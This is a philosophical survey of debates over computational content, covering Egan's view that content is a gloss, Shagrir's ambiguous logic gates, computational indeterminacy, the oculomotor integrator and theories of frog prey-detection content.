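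Egan gives a similar answer about assumptions that seem to be part of the mechanism. Shimon Ullman proved that three views of four points, not all in one plane, are enough to determine their arrangement in space if the points belong to a rigid body. A visual process that relies on this result will usually succeed where most things are rigid. If most things were as flexible as jellyfish, it would carry out the same steps and get the shapes wrong. Egan therefore holds that the process "assumes" rigidity only in the sense that it succeeds if things are rigid.

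The argument about the relocated person became weaker when Egan later made general facts about the environment part of the theory proper. That part of the theory is then no longer true of the person who moves. The rest still applies to that person, which is enough for individualism about the states. But a theory with one component tied to our environment is closer to Burge's description than the 1991 paper allows.

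### Segal, Cummins and an assumption they seem to share with Burge

Gabriel Segal replied to Burge in *Seeing What Is Not There* (1989). He agreed that Marr's theory assigns contents, but rejected step 2 and held that the contents are narrow. According to Segal, what a state represents at one stage of processing is "tightly constrained by what is exploited at the next stage". This suggests that a theorist has no reason to assign a content more specific than later processes need.

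Egan objects that a content suited to every environment would be "wildly disjunctive". It would have to cover object boundaries, shadows, and whatever else would normally cause the same input in any possible environment. She can't see what such a content could explain about later processing that an uninterpreted feature of the image could not. This is a good objection to a content that lists all the possible causes, but a defender of narrow content might hope to specify it in some other way.

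Cummins argued for narrow content for a different reason. He held that computational theorists must assume that the capacities they study stay the same whatever the system's history and surroundings, so they need a kind of content that stays the same too. Egan accepts the premise but not the conclusion, which follows only if changing a computational state's content makes it a different state. She notes that Cummins's own account of computation doesn't require this. For example, the stops on the three-wheel machine keep their letters whether we interpret the machine as adding or multiplying.

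The positions are easier to compare if we set out three claims that cannot all be true:

- Physical duplicates share their computational states.
- Theorists assign broad contents to these states, so duplicates can differ in the contents of their states.
- A computational state has its content essentially, so that with a different content it would be a different state.

Burge accepts that physical duplicates can differ in content and that a state's content is essential to it, so he concludes that duplicates can be in different states. Defenders of narrow content typically accept that duplicates share the same states and that content is essential, so they conclude that the contents must be the same as well. Egan denies that content is essential. She can then say that theorists sort states narrowly and interpret them broadly, a combination most participants in the debate had thought impossible.

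*In Defence of Narrow Mindedness* (Egan, 1999) presents this as a way to keep two intuitions that seemed to conflict. One is that you and your duplicate are alike in what matters to psychology, so the same generalizations should cover you both. The other is that your surroundings help determine what you are thinking about. If you are both thirsty, the same computational state may be about water in you and about the local substitute in your duplicate.

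### The visex and the audex

In 1991, Martin Davies devised an example in which the surroundings that differ are inside the animal. One creature's visual system has a component, the *visex*, that computes the depth of a scene from binocular disparity, the small differences between the images in the two eyes. Another creature's auditory system has a physically identical component, the *audex*, that computes a property of sounds. If the two components were swapped, neither creature would behave any differently, and the processes inside their heads would go on as before.

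Davies used the example against individualism, whereas Egan uses it to argue that the visex and the audex are one mechanism with two uses. But both can accept everything that happens in the example. Either component helps the creature judge depth when it is in the visual system and hear when it is in the auditory system. Swapping the components shows that they are interchangeable, which follows from their being physically identical. It can't settle whether a science of vision should classify a component by its make-up or by its job, the question that Orlandi's barometer also raises.

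Egan's classification is narrower than individualism requires. An individualist has to disregard only what lies outside the organism, and could count the visex and the audex as different mechanisms because they normally occupy different places in the animal. Egan treats the rest of the organism as part of the component's environment. She therefore regards the difference between "narrow" and "broad" as a matter of degree. A theorist may consider only the component, or also its place in the organism, or also the organism's history and surroundings.

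Egan's account implies that the states in a computational theory of vision are not essentially visual. Keith Butler and Lawrence Shapiro considered this almost a refutation of the account. Egan accepts the implication. In her view, a visual state is just a state to which we assign visual content in the interpretation suited to the actual environment.

Egan still needs that content to describe how the component contributes to the animal's life. If we know that the visex's output concerns depth, we can understand why an arm-control system would use it. A list of the values passed between the two systems would not make this clear. She says that interpreting the inputs and outputs of such components "seems unavoidable" if we hope to explain how they interact to produce complex behaviour.

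### Why theorists choose broad content

This account allows a theorist to assign narrow contents, but Egan expects broad ones because they suit the bridging role. A theory of vision has to explain how an animal recovers the layout of its surroundings from flat images. If we interpret some of the animal's internal states as representing the depth and orientation of surfaces, we can see that the mechanism recovers these facts in its normal environment. If we instead assigned a content that was the same in every possible environment, we would need further information about how the state relates to surfaces in our environment before we could see this.

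The argument applies beyond vision, since people usually ask about cognitive capacities in everyday language, which refers to public objects. Egan makes an exception for arithmetic. Two plus three is five in any environment, so interpreting a calculator's states as numbers does not require mentioning the calculator's surroundings.

Egan also finds this preference in Marr's work. Marr interpreted the structures in his "2.5-D sketch", a description of the visible surfaces from the viewer's position, as representing how those surfaces are oriented. Individual zero-crossings don't match any easily described feature of the scene, so he interpreted them as representing discontinuities in the image. Egan counts these discontinuities as narrow contents but calls them Marr's "content of last resort". If single zero-crossings tracked the edges of objects in another environment, she would expect a theorist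 to interpret them as representing edges.

Her 1999 account leaves slightly more room for narrow content than her 1992 paper, where she saw no sign that Marr was interested in interpreting states as representing anything but the scene. It is also debatable how narrow the image-based contents are. A retinal image is inside the animal, so duplicate animals share it. But the image is outside the visex, and the audex, an exact duplicate of the visex, has no retinal image to represent. A content can therefore be narrow relative to a whole animal but broad relative to one of its parts.

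### Visua, Twin Visua and edgedows

Egan uses a story adapted from Segal's paper to examine what a theorist gains or loses by choosing a more general content. Visua is a mechanism that computes the depth of nearby objects from the disparity between retinal images. It succeeds partly because its states vary with the edges of objects, and the theory informally describes it as representing edges.

Twin Visua is Visua's physical duplicate on Twin Earth, where light behaves differently. The two mechanisms compute the same functions by the same algorithms in the same neural hardware. But Twin Visua's states vary with shadows, not with the edges of objects. On Twin Earth, keeping track of shadows helps an organism see what is where, so Twin Visua is also a visual mechanism.

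The theorist who described Visua has written a popular textbook, and an editor asks for a new edition to sell on both planets. The formal part can stay the same, but the interpretation has to change because "edge" is wrong for Twin Earth and "shadow" is wrong for Earth. The theorist therefore invents a more general property, the *edgedow*, which includes both edges and shadows, and writes that the mechanism represents edgedows.

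Edgedow fits two environments, whereas "edge" fits only one, but it is still a broad content because a physical duplicate need not share it. Edgedow is a property of things in the environment. On Triplet Earth, where light behaves differently again, a third duplicate might track something that is neither an edge nor a shadow.

Sales on Earth fall because readers dislike the unfamiliar word "edgedows" and need a long appendix to relate it to the edges they had asked about. The editor had been considering an intergalactic edition, with a content that would suit Visua in any environment. She drops that idea and commissions a separate interpretation for each world, to accompany the same computational account.

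| Content | Where it applies | What it helps to explain | What the theorist must add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge | Earth | How the animal locates objects on Earth | A different content for Twin Earth |
| Shadow | Twin Earth | How the animal locates things on Twin Earth | A different content for Earth |
| Edgedow | Both planets | What the mechanism tracks on both | How edgedows relate to edges on Earth and shadows on Twin Earth |
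| A fully narrow content | Any environment | What all duplicates have in common | How it relates to anything the animal sees |

The choice also affects the normative role of content, as it did for the shadow on the wall, although Egan doesn't draw this consequence from the story. When a shadow on Earth puts Visua into the state that an edge usually produces, the state is mistaken if it represents an edge and accurate if it represents an edgedow. If the content included every possible normal cause, mistakes would be even rarer, because almost anything that produced the state would be its normal cause in some world. A theorist who wants to explain an animal's mistakes therefore has a reason to prefer "edge" besides its being easier to read.

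Egan takes the story to show that an interpretation in terms of the environment is mainly a gloss for a local audience. Burge could accept the story but reject this conclusion. The editor ends up with one computational account and two sets of broad contents, and Burge's argument also implies that Visua represents edges and Twin Visua represents shadows. Poor sales of the edgedow edition show that readers on Earth want to know about edges, but they are not evidence that Visua's relation to edges is less real or matters only to those readers.

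### Peacocke on explaining states that have content

Christopher Peacocke objects to the idea that computation is formal. Psychologists often want to explain how a person comes to be in a state with a certain content, such as seeing that a surface slopes away. If computation is formal, one uninterpreted state explains another, and nothing seems to explain why the person's state has that content. In a passage that Egan quotes, Peacocke calls this a "massive mismatch between means and ends". He proposes instead that computation can involve content, with an algorithm computing the content of a later state from the contents of earlier ones.

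Egan complains that he does not say clearly enough what such an algorithm would be. Her main reply is that his worry depends on an unjustified demand that facts about content be explained in terms of content, and that facts involving the environment be explained in terms of states we classify by reference to the environment. The first half of this demand conflicts with her view that a theory of meaning should not start from states with built-in meaning. She lets us say that a mechanism computes the slope of a surface, but only as a loose way of speaking.

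Peacocke had already allowed that a formal theory, with added facts about the environment, might explain how an organism interacts with its surroundings. But he also wanted an explanation of why the organism is in a state that *by definition* involves those surroundings. Egan answers that a science, chemistry included, does not have to preserve the categories people had before they began it.

A comparison with sunburn supports her on this point. Sunburn is skin damage caused by the sun, so identical damage caused by a sunlamp would not be sunburn. A doctor can still explain a case of sunburn by describing what ultraviolet light does to skin and adding that the light came from the sun, without assuming a special kind of skin cell that is solar by nature.

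But the comparison works because we know what has to be added to skin damage to make it sunburn. What makes a formal state a perception of a slope is much less clear. Egan would add the conditions that the state varies with the slope in the normal environment, that the system uses it appropriately, and that we are trying to explain sight. Peacocke might accept the first two but deny that what we are trying to explain affects what the person perceives.

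### From sorting states to explaining success

The duplicates give Egan a strong case that theorists can sort states without regard to the environment, but they don't show that theorists must do so. Egan made this second point in 1991, arguing against Jerry Fodor. Fodor held that sciences classify things by their causal powers, that duplicates have the same causal powers, and that a scientific psychology must therefore be individualistic.

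Egan replied with a story about two answering machines. One, designed for single people, announces "I love you. Please leave a message." The other belongs to the Isle of View Hotel and announces "Isle of View. Please leave a message." The machines are physically identical and make the same sounds. An engineer would group the machines together, while a linguist would distinguish the two messages, and both would be right. Egan concluded that a psychology of mechanisms will probably be individualistic, whereas social psychology, which studies behaviour in a particular setting, probably won't be.

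In 1999 she added the general argument that narrow categories allow wider generalizations. A theory that ignores the difference between Earth and Twin Earth applies to Visua on both, which is an advantage, other things being equal. But narrow categories separate things that a vision scientist may want to group together. One animal may judge depth from disparity and another from motion, using different functions and different neurons. A generalization about how animals use information about depth would cover both but leave out the audex. So which categories are more general depends on the cases we want to compare.

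Orlandi raises a different objection, that content can be genuine even if Egan is right that it is not essential. A state in a toad's visual system might have had another meaning in another system, or none, but it doesn't follow that the state lacks a genuine meaning in the toad. Orlandi sides here with the philosopher William Ramsey, who also rejects Egan's argument from indeterminacy.

This seems right. A ten-pound note would be worthless in a country with no connection to Britain, and a physically perfect forgery is worthless even in Britain. A genuine note is still worth ten pounds here, and its value helps explain why a shopkeeper accepts it. A ticket machine accepts the note because of its size and ink, so it would accept the forgery too. The note's value is real and helps explain some things, but it isn't essential to the paper, and the machine doesn't respond to it.

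Egan therefore needs more than duplicates to show that cognitive content belongs to a gloss. She also argues that we choose among the candidates for a state's content partly by our explanatory interests, but Visua and the visex don't strengthen that argument. Egan and a realist about content agree on what Visua's states vary with on each planet and on how the animals use them, so the twins can't settle their dispute. The realist says that these relations give the states their contents, and that the contents help to explain why the animals succeed. Egan says that the relations already explain the success.

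Egan argues that physical duplicates must be computational duplicates because the same *class* of realization functions applies to both, so any computational description available for one is available for the other. But if several descriptions fit the same physical system, something has to determine which computation the system actually performs. Her argument about individuation also assumes that neither the system's surroundings nor the contents of its states do this. If either did, Visua and Twin Visua could be physically identical and still compute different functions.

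## Thought experiments about ambiguous logic gates: whether content fixes the computation

Logic gates are the simplest systems that fit several computational descriptions. A gate takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and gives one output. An OR gate outputs 1 if at least one input is 1, and an AND gate outputs 1 only if both are. In a real circuit the inputs and outputs are voltages, so somebody has to decide which voltage counts as 1. Shagrir describes a gate S whose output is high if either input is high, where high means between 5 and 10 volts and low means below 5.

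| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | With high as 1 | With low as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| high | high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| high | low | high | 1, 0 → 1 | 0, 1 → 0 |
| low | high | high | 0, 1 → 1 | 1, 0 → 0 |
| low | low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |

With high as 1, S computes OR. With low as 1, the same gate computes AND.

Shagrir then connects S to an arm with touch sensors on the left and right sides of its grasping surface. In one arrangement, a touch makes the sensor's voltage high, and a high output moves the arm. The other arrangement uses low voltage for both the touch and the movement.

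| Touch | First arm: inputs and output | First arm | Second arm: inputs and output | Second arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither side | low, low → low | still | high, high → high | still |
| left only | high, low → high | moves | low, high → high | still |
| right only | low, high → high | moves | high, low → high | still |
| both sides | high, high → high | moves | low, low → low | moves |

The first arm moves if we touch at least one side, and it seems natural to explain this by saying that S computes OR. The second moves only if we touch both sides, which suggests that S computes AND. But S is the same gate in both arms, so nothing inside it can make OR the right description in one and AND in the other. Shagrir's answer is that the descriptions differ because high voltages represent touches in the first arm, while low voltages represent them in the second.

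This creates a problem for Egan, who holds that cognitive content belongs to the gloss. If cognitive content determines which function a system computes, the computation also belongs partly to the gloss. But Egan says computational structures are "as real as written texts, maps and so on".

The example is less decisive than it looks, since the AND reading also describes the first arm correctly. The arm stays still when the left side *and* the right side are untouched. OR seems the better explanation because we asked why the arm moves. Someone who wanted to know why it sometimes stays still might prefer AND. Knowing what the voltages represent doesn't settle the choice between OR and AND, because high can represent a touch and low no touch on either reading. We also have to decide whether a touch counts as 1 or 0.

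### A gate with three voltages

Shagrir, in *The Nature of Physical Computation*, gives an example in which two readings of a gate group its voltages differently, rather than swapping 0 and 1. Gate P distinguishes low, medium and high voltages. Its output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise. P computes AND if we count only high as 1, and OR if we count both medium and high as 1. When both inputs are medium, for example, P takes 0 and 0 to 0 on the first reading but 1 and 1 to 1 on the second.

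Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir distinguish these cases in *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy*. P has *functional* indeterminacy, which concerns how to group physical states, and S has *interpretative* indeterminacy, which concerns what values to assign to the groups. In Egan's terms, P leaves the realization function open and S leaves the interpretation function open. A slide rule puts interpretative indeterminacy to practical use. It physically adds two lengths, but its marks follow a logarithmic scale, so the user reads off a product.

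Ambiguous gates can also form larger ambiguous machines. Suppose we send the same inputs to P and to another gate, Q. Q's output is high if exactly one input is high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise.

| Inputs | Output of P | Output of Q | Only high is 1 | Medium and high are 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | low | 00 | 00 |
| one low, one high | medium | high | 01 | 11 |
| high, high | high | medium | 10 | 11 |

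If only high voltage counts as 1, gates P and Q together add their inputs. Two high inputs give 10, which is 2 in binary. If medium voltage also counts as 1, both gates compute OR, and the outputs are not sums. The claim that these gates have two readings is much weaker than the notorious claim that almost any physical system can be mapped onto almost any program. Both readings use the same voltages, at the same place and time, and group only neighbouring voltage ranges.

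Shagrir builds a general argument on such cases.

1. A physical system can implement several formal structures at once.
2. We may count one of these structures as its computation in one context and a different structure in another.
3. Something must therefore select the structure that counts.
4. The contents of the system's states select it, at least in part.

To support step 2, he compares the P–Q machine with another machine that adds but has no second reading. If we used both machines for addition, we would ignore the extra structure in the P–Q machine and say that the two perform the same computation. If we later gave the P–Q machine a task that relied on its two OR gates, we would no longer say that their computations are the same.

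Under step 4, the computation depends on which voltages share a content, so a change of content doesn't always change the computation. P computes AND if its low and medium outputs both stand for apples and its high output stands for oranges, but it computes OR if medium comes to stand for oranges too. Replacing apples and oranges with green and red doesn't change the computation. Shagrir therefore agrees with Burge that a system's computational identity depends on content, because content always determines how we group the voltages, but he agrees with Egan that the computation stays the same if the same groups are given new contents. However, his test doesn't determine whether gate S computes OR or AND, because high and low have different contents on either reading.

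### Content, surroundings or the voltages themselves

Philosophers who accept step 4 hold a semantic view of computation. Mark Sprevak, for example, argues that we can't classify a simple gate like S until we know which voltage represents 1. But if content helps to fix the computation, using computation to explain meaning seems circular. Shagrir replies that a theory can avoid the circle only by also explaining, in terms that don't mention meaning, how the computational states get their contents. That is a substantial requirement, and it leaves computation explaining less than it is supposed to in many computational theories of mind.

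Others accept that something outside the gate selects the function but deny that it has to be content. Piccinini (2008) argues in *Computation without Representation* that computational states depend on functional properties, which a mechanistic explanation can specify without mentioning meaning. On Shagrir's account of this view, the relevant properties may include a mechanism's relations to its immediate surroundings, such as an animal's sensory receptors and muscle fibres. If P is connected to an arm that moves only when the output is high, we have a reason to group medium with low and say that P computes AND.

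Shagrir replies by adding a third kind of movement, a medium one produced by a medium output. We then can't say whether P computes AND or OR until we decide whether a medium movement counts as moving. We could look at what the movements achieve in the environment and find that only large ones reach apples, but medium movements might reach small apples. Shagrir claims only that nobody has shown that an appeal to the environment always works, not that it must fail.

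Biological function may help determine which computation an animal performs. If the animal's ancestors survived because large movements brought them fruit, while medium movements brought nothing, we have a reason to group medium with low. That reason depends on the animal's history, not on what its states represent.

Shagrir also describes a case in which function and content conflict. P's medium and high outputs both encode oranges, and its low output encodes apples, but the arm moves only when the output is high. He argues that OR is the relevant function for explaining how the system sorts fruit, even though AND explains the arm's movement. Piccinini could ask why a medium output encodes an orange when the arm stays still, as it does for an apple. If it does so because medium outputs reliably occur when oranges are present, then this correlation already explains the sorting, and Egan includes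 correlations of this kind in the theory proper.

A third group of philosophers thinks we don't have to choose between OR and AND. In *Individuation Without Representation*, Dewhurst (2016) grants that a gate's logical function is indeterminate until we assign content to its voltages, but holds that its computation is just the pattern of voltages in its table. S differs from its mirror image, a gate whose output is high only when both inputs are high. If we put the two gates in one circuit, we could tell them apart without deciding which one computes AND.

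On this view, an adder that distinguishes three voltages and one that distinguishes two perform different computations, even if they run the same algorithm. Dewhurst admits that, taken to its extreme, the view might imply that no two devices perform the same computation, because no two are physically identical. He suggests that experts could decide which physical differences matter, but he is unsure how best to respond. Coelho Mollo, whose proposal Shagrir discusses, avoids part of the problem. He ignores the particular voltages and considers only how many kinds of input a device distinguishes and what it does with them. Devices made of different materials can then perform the same computation, but two-voltage and three-voltage adders still can't.

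Shagrir thinks this misdescribes how we classify machines. Suppose a factory makes a batch of sensors that all work by computing the same function, and we later discover that some of them also implement a second one. We would still say that they all perform the same computation. He adds that vision scientists treat the zero-crossings in Marr's theory as a computational explanation of edge detection, whether or not the mechanism has finer structure. Dewhurst can reply that what the sensors share is an algorithm. The dispute is then partly about what to call a computation, but it still matters to Egan, whose theory proper is supposed to include the function as well as the physical pattern.

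### Egan's reply

In *Author’s Reply to Oron Shagrir*, Egan argues that the difference between the two arms is causal. How S responds to a given voltage is an internal fact that depends on its causal organization. The relevant external facts are about which voltages reach S, not about what represents what. These facts may support a gloss in terms of touch, but the gloss neither explains the movement nor determines the computation. Egan says that once we specify what S does at each voltage, its computational description is fully determinate.

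She is right about the movement, because someone who knows the table for S, which voltage a touch produces and which output moves the arm can predict everything both arms do without asking what the voltages represent. Her wording suggests that S works as an OR gate at high voltages and as an AND gate at low ones. That isn't quite accurate, since S follows the same four-line table in both arms, but her point still holds if we attribute the difference to how S is connected.

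Egan's reply leaves it unclear what remains in the theory proper. If the computational description of S is only its voltage table, she has in effect adopted Dewhurst's view, and OR and AND are no longer part of the theory. Shagrir anticipates this, arguing that if a computational theory doesn't distinguish the OR explanation from the AND explanation, mathematical content is as much a gloss as cognitive content. This would be a large concession for Egan, because her accounts of Marr's filter and of reaching both depend on the mathematical function the mechanism computes.

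Egan could instead include the connections in the theory proper, along with other facts about the normal environment. The theory would then include the causal facts that the first arm moves after a touch on either side and the second only after touches on both. These facts contain everything about OR and AND that we need to explain the movements, but they are facts about the arms. If they also determined what S computes, two physically identical gates could compute different functions, and Egan's claim that physical duplicates are computational duplicates would be false of gates. To keep that claim, she has to say that S computes the same function in both arms and that only the whole arms, which differ physically, compute different functions.

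Egan can still describe the gate S mathematically. "OR, with high as 1" and "AND, with low as 1" both describe the same outputs for the gate's four input combinations. Curtis-Trudel defends a similar view, that a physical system has a unique computational identity relative to a fixed scheme for labelling its states. Shagrir doubts that this view is realist enough for Egan, but it fits her comparison between mathematical content and measurement.

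Gate P is harder for Egan, because its AND and OR descriptions leave out different facts. She could include P's full table in the theory proper and let the connections determine which voltage differences matter. This works if the arm either moves or stays still. If it has three kinds of movement, the theorist has to decide which behaviour to explain. Papayannopoulos and colleagues cite earlier work by Egan as an example of the view that scientists' explanatory aims select the computation. If she still accepts this view, Shagrir is right that our choice between AND and OR resembles a choice of gloss. The structures can still be real, since P's voltages fit both descriptions whatever we want to explain.

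### Causal relevance and evidence

If content does select the computation, it may also help to cause behaviour. In *From Computational Indeterminacy to the Causal Relevance of Mental Content*, Harbecke and Shagrir (2026) start from the common assumption that computations are not sensitive to content. They argue that content can still be causally relevant, because one physical state can realize several formal structures. Some philosophers instead infer from the same assumption that content is causally irrelevant, although in everyday life what we represent seems indispensable to what we do.

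Shagrir's book explains how content could matter to a process that is insensitive to it. The contents of the voltages may determine whether low and medium count as a single state of P. Once they count as one state, what that state stands for makes no difference to the process.

This gives content a role in classifying the process, but a causal role requires more. Suppose P's medium output comes to represent oranges instead of apples, while the gate, its connections, the voltages and the arm's movements stay the same. On Shagrir's view, P now computes OR instead of AND, so we might name a different computational state as the cause of the arm's movement. Whether the causes differ or only our descriptions of them depends on how higher-level causes relate to physical ones, and Harbecke and Shagrir remain neutral on that.

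Scientists also have to choose between computational descriptions, whatever makes one of them correct. Miłkowski (2017) points out in *The False Dichotomy Between Causal Realization and Semantic Computation* that without information about how a circuit is used, we can't tell OR from AND on the semantic view either. Other parts of the device may provide clues. If a gate often occurs with inverters, which turn high into low and low into high, the combination may make most sense as "if … then" built from NOT and OR. If a device responds when two receptors are active, its gate may be computing AND. But this evidence isn't conclusive, because what we take to be activity in the receptors might be their silent state.

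Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir (2022), in *Computational indeterminacy and explanations in cognitive science*, are more optimistic. They compare the problem to a familiar one in science, where the same evidence often fits several theories. Scientists still have ways of choosing among physical hypotheses, and the paper argues that the same methods can give them rational grounds for selecting one computational description.

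This seems right as an account of how to choose, but the comparison is imperfect because rival physical hypotheses usually can't all be true, while P fits both the AND and the OR descriptions. Evidence about the rest of the system can show which description helps explain a particular capacity, but not that the other description of the gate is false.

In *The Indeterminacy of Computation*, Fresco, Copeland and Wolf argue that, except in special cases, a system's physical dynamics don't determine which function it computes. They therefore urge caution in explaining what a neural system does by saying that it computes a particular function. They also suggest that one neural structure may perform several cognitive functions. So even a complete recording of a brain circuit's activity might not be enough to establish what the circuit computes. Researchers might also need to know which differences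 in its output affect the rest of the brain, and which of the animal's abilities they are trying to explain.

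## Case studies from brain research: whether content explains or only describes

The oculomotor integrator is a brain circuit with the well-understood function of holding the eyes still. When we look from one thing to another, a short burst of nerve impulses makes the eyes jump. The burst stops when the eyes reach their target, but the eye muscles have to keep pulling or the eyes would drift back towards the centre. Shadmehr (2017), in *Distinct neural circuits for control of movement vs. holding still*, explains that one circuit produces the burst and the integrator turns it into the steady activity that holds the eyes in place.

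The integrator's input resembles eye velocity. Its output, according to *Neuronal basis of horizontal eye velocity-to-position integration*, a study that recorded from goldfish, is a sustained firing rate proportional to eye position. To get a position from a velocity we have to add up the velocity over time, which is the operation mathematicians call integration:

*E*(*t*) = *E*(0) + ∫ *v*(*s*) d*s*, with *s* running from 0 to *t*.

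*E* is eye position and *v* is eye velocity. The table uses invented numbers to show an eye movement of 5 degrees in steps of a hundredth of a second. The input cells fire one more impulse per second for every 2 degrees per second of velocity. The output cells fire 50 times a second when the eyes point straight ahead, and 4 more times a second for each degree to the right.

| Step | Eye velocity (degrees per second) | Eye position (degrees) | Input cells (impulses per second above rest) | Output cells (impulses per second) |
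|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 50 | 54 |
| 2 | 300 | 4 | 150 | 66 |
| 3 | 100 | 5 | 50 | 70 |
| 4 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 70 |

The position and the output rate are both running totals, with different constants. Each step adds 0.01 times the velocity to the position, so step 2 adds 3 degrees. Each step also adds 0.08 times the input rate to the output rate, so step 2 adds 12 impulses per second.

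Shagrir (2006), in *Why we view the brain as a computer*, thinks computational explanations explain because of this match. Even if we knew what the input cells encode and could trace every chemical and electrical step from input to output, we might still ask why the output encodes a position rather than a colour, since none of those steps depends on what anything represents. Shagrir answers that the mathematical relation between the cells mirrors a relation between the things they encode. He applies the idea to the integrator in *The Brain as an Input–Output Model of the World* (2018), noting that integration relates both the cells and the things they encode. The input encodes velocity, the output totals the input, and position is the total of velocity, so the output encodes position.

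His most detailed example in 2006 concerns a related problem. To locate a target relative to its head, a monkey has to combine the direction of its eyes with the place where the target's image falls on the retina. If its eyes point 20 degrees to the right and the target is 10 degrees to the right of where it is looking, the target is 30 degrees to the right of its head. Richard Andersen and colleagues recorded from cells in the monkey's parietal cortex and found that 15% responded only to eye position, 21% responded to the retinal location of a stimulus regardless of eye position, and 57% combined the two.

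Zipser and Andersen then trained an artificial network on the task, with 64 input units for the retinal image and 32 for eye position. The units in its middle layer came to behave like the cells that combine both kinds of information. In a simplified notation, the activity of one such unit is

*p* = (*ke* + *b*) exp(−(*r* − *r*₀)²/2σ²),

where *e* is the eye position, *r* is the target's location on the retina and *r*₀ is the location to which the unit responds most. The constants *k* and *b* set how strongly eye position scales the response, and σ sets how quickly the response falls off around *r*₀. Shagrir argues that the formula explains how the cells carry combined information only because its terms correspond to real quantities. For example, *r* − *r*₀ corresponds to a distance on the retina.

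### What the mirroring shows

The explanation of the integrator relies on three facts: the input rate varies with eye velocity, the output rate is the integral of the input rate, and eye position is the integral of eye velocity. Egan can put all three in the theory proper, since they concern a function and some correlations. Shagrir himself says it is far from clear that neuroscientists mean much more than a causal relation between stimuli and responses when they write "represents" or "encodes".

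Shagrir and Bechtel (2017), in *Marr's computational level and delineating phenomena*, allow that the contents assigned to cells in the retina and visual cortex may be only a gloss, but they insist that an explanation must include facts about the environment. Suppose each eye's image contains four similar dots. There are sixteen possible pairs of a dot in one image with a dot in the other, and only four are correct. Marr and Tomaso Poggio proposed that the visual system uses each dot only once and favours pairings in which depth changes smoothly. This works because a point on a surface is in one place at a time and most surfaces are smooth. In a world of spiky objects, the same computation would not find the right pairs. We could learn from a complete description of the neurons how the system pairs dots, but not why this way of pairing them succeeds.

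Shagrir and Bechtel criticize Egan for disregarding such facts, but her later theory proper includes them. Their argument shows that an explanation of vision has to mention relations in the world, but not that it has to describe internal states as being about those relations.

In *Function-Theoretic Explanation and the Search for Neural Mechanisms*, Egan argues that we understand a circuit better once we recognize it as an integrator, even if we can't yet say which neurons do what. This also lets us predict outputs that nobody has recorded. She is replying to philosophers who hold that a model explains only if its variables correspond to parts of the mechanism. One of them, David Kaplan, objects that Zipser and Andersen's network fails this test, because its units correspond only loosely to neurons and rival models also have some support.

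The integrator also shows how much the choice of content can matter. Suppose damage makes the circuit lose a tenth of its extra firing at each step. After the movement, its output falls from 70 to 68 and then to 66.2, and the eyes drift from 5 degrees back to 4.5 and then 4.05. The damaged circuit computes a slightly different function, and we call this a fault because the circuit's task is to hold the eyes still. We can identify the fault by knowing the task, without knowing what the firing represents.

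Suppose the circuit is healthy but a drug has paralysed the eye muscles. The output rises to 70 while the eyes stay at 0. If the output represents where the eyes are, it is mistaken, but if it is an instruction about where they should be, it is fine and the muscles have failed to carry it out. Firing rates and eye positions under normal conditions fit both readings, so to choose between the readings we would have to look at how other circuits use the signal, for example whether any of them uses it to compute where the eyes are pointing.

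### Fly, food or small dark moving thing

The frog's prey-catching reflex raises a similar question about whether the state that triggers the snap represents a fly, food or a small dark moving thing. Egan holds that the answer depends on the theorist's aims. Some philosophers believe instead that facts about the frog settle it, although they disagree about which facts.

Karen Neander looks at what the animal can detect. Heemskerk, drawing on her 2017 book, presents her argument with an invented colour, "grue". Something is grue if it is green and seen before 2040, or blue and seen later. Until 2040, a state that correlates with green things correlates equally well with grue ones. But Neander points out that a grue detector would need a green detector, a blue detector and a clock to switch between them, so an animal with no such clock can't represent grue. A toad's visual system likewise responds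 to how things look and move, not to whether they are nutritious, so on this approach its state represents small dark moving things.

In *Representation in Cognitive Science – Replies*, the philosopher Nicholas Shea looks instead at the consequences of the behaviour, and asks what caused the frog's disposition to snap to persist. Frogs that snapped in the right direction swallowed flies, and so survived and reproduced. The flies' black colour did not help the frogs survive. We could still mention it when explaining their survival, but we would have to add that most little black things nearby are flies. Shea calls an explanation *unmediated* if it needs no such addition, and he assigns the frog's representation the content that appears in the unmediated explanation.

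| Content | Does the frog's visual system respond to it directly? | Did it help frogs survive? | If the frog snaps at a dark pellet, its state is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small dark moving thing | Yes | Only because such things are usually flies | accurate |
| Fly | No, only to how a fly looks and moves | Yes | mistaken |
| Food | No | Yes | mistaken |

Shea admits that the content remains somewhat indeterminate, since the cause of survival might be the fly as a biological kind or as a flying nutritious object. He also says that real nervous systems usually use such an early signal for several purposes, which would favour a content like "little black thing". His answer, "fly", applies to the simplified frog that philosophers discuss, in which one signal leads directly to one behaviour.

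Egan objects that many objective causal relations connect the frog to its surroundings. In her view, Shea prefers unmediated explanations because we find them clear, so his account still depends on the theorist's interests. Shea replies that clarity is only a side effect. Similarly, longer texts tend to be harder to explain, but a text's length is determined by its number of words, not by that difficulty.

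Shea illustrates this with a rat in a maze. When the rat is at location *L*, a cell in its brain fires, and after some internal processing the rat takes an efficient route to food. The reward reinforces the whole process. Shea requires only a weak correlation between a state *R* and a condition *C*, namely that *P*(*C*|*R*) > *P*(*C*). Suppose the rat spends 5% of its time at *L*, but is there 80% of the time when the cell fires. If there is a black dot at *L* and nowhere else, the same figures apply to being near the dot, so the correlation doesn't distinguish the two conditions. But the behaviour succeeds because the rat is at *L*. If we moved the dot, the rat's route from *L* would still lead to the food, whereas if we moved the rat, the same route would miss it.

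This test does not apply directly to states at intermediate stages. Shea describes a system that combines two states, one correlated with surface colour and the other with local motion, to produce a third that correlates with an object's direction of motion. Only the object's direction helps to explain why the organism learned to reach where it did. Colour and local motion explain how the third state comes to correlate with direction. The contents of the first two states therefore have to fit the steps of the computation, which rules out most of the things they correlate with as their contents.

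### Whether content has any work left to do

Egan's second objection is that Shea's account makes content unnecessary. If the facts that fix content already explain the behaviour, we can cite those facts and leave content out. For example, we can explain why the frog gets fed by saying that its internal state reliably correlates with flies and triggers a snap in the right direction.

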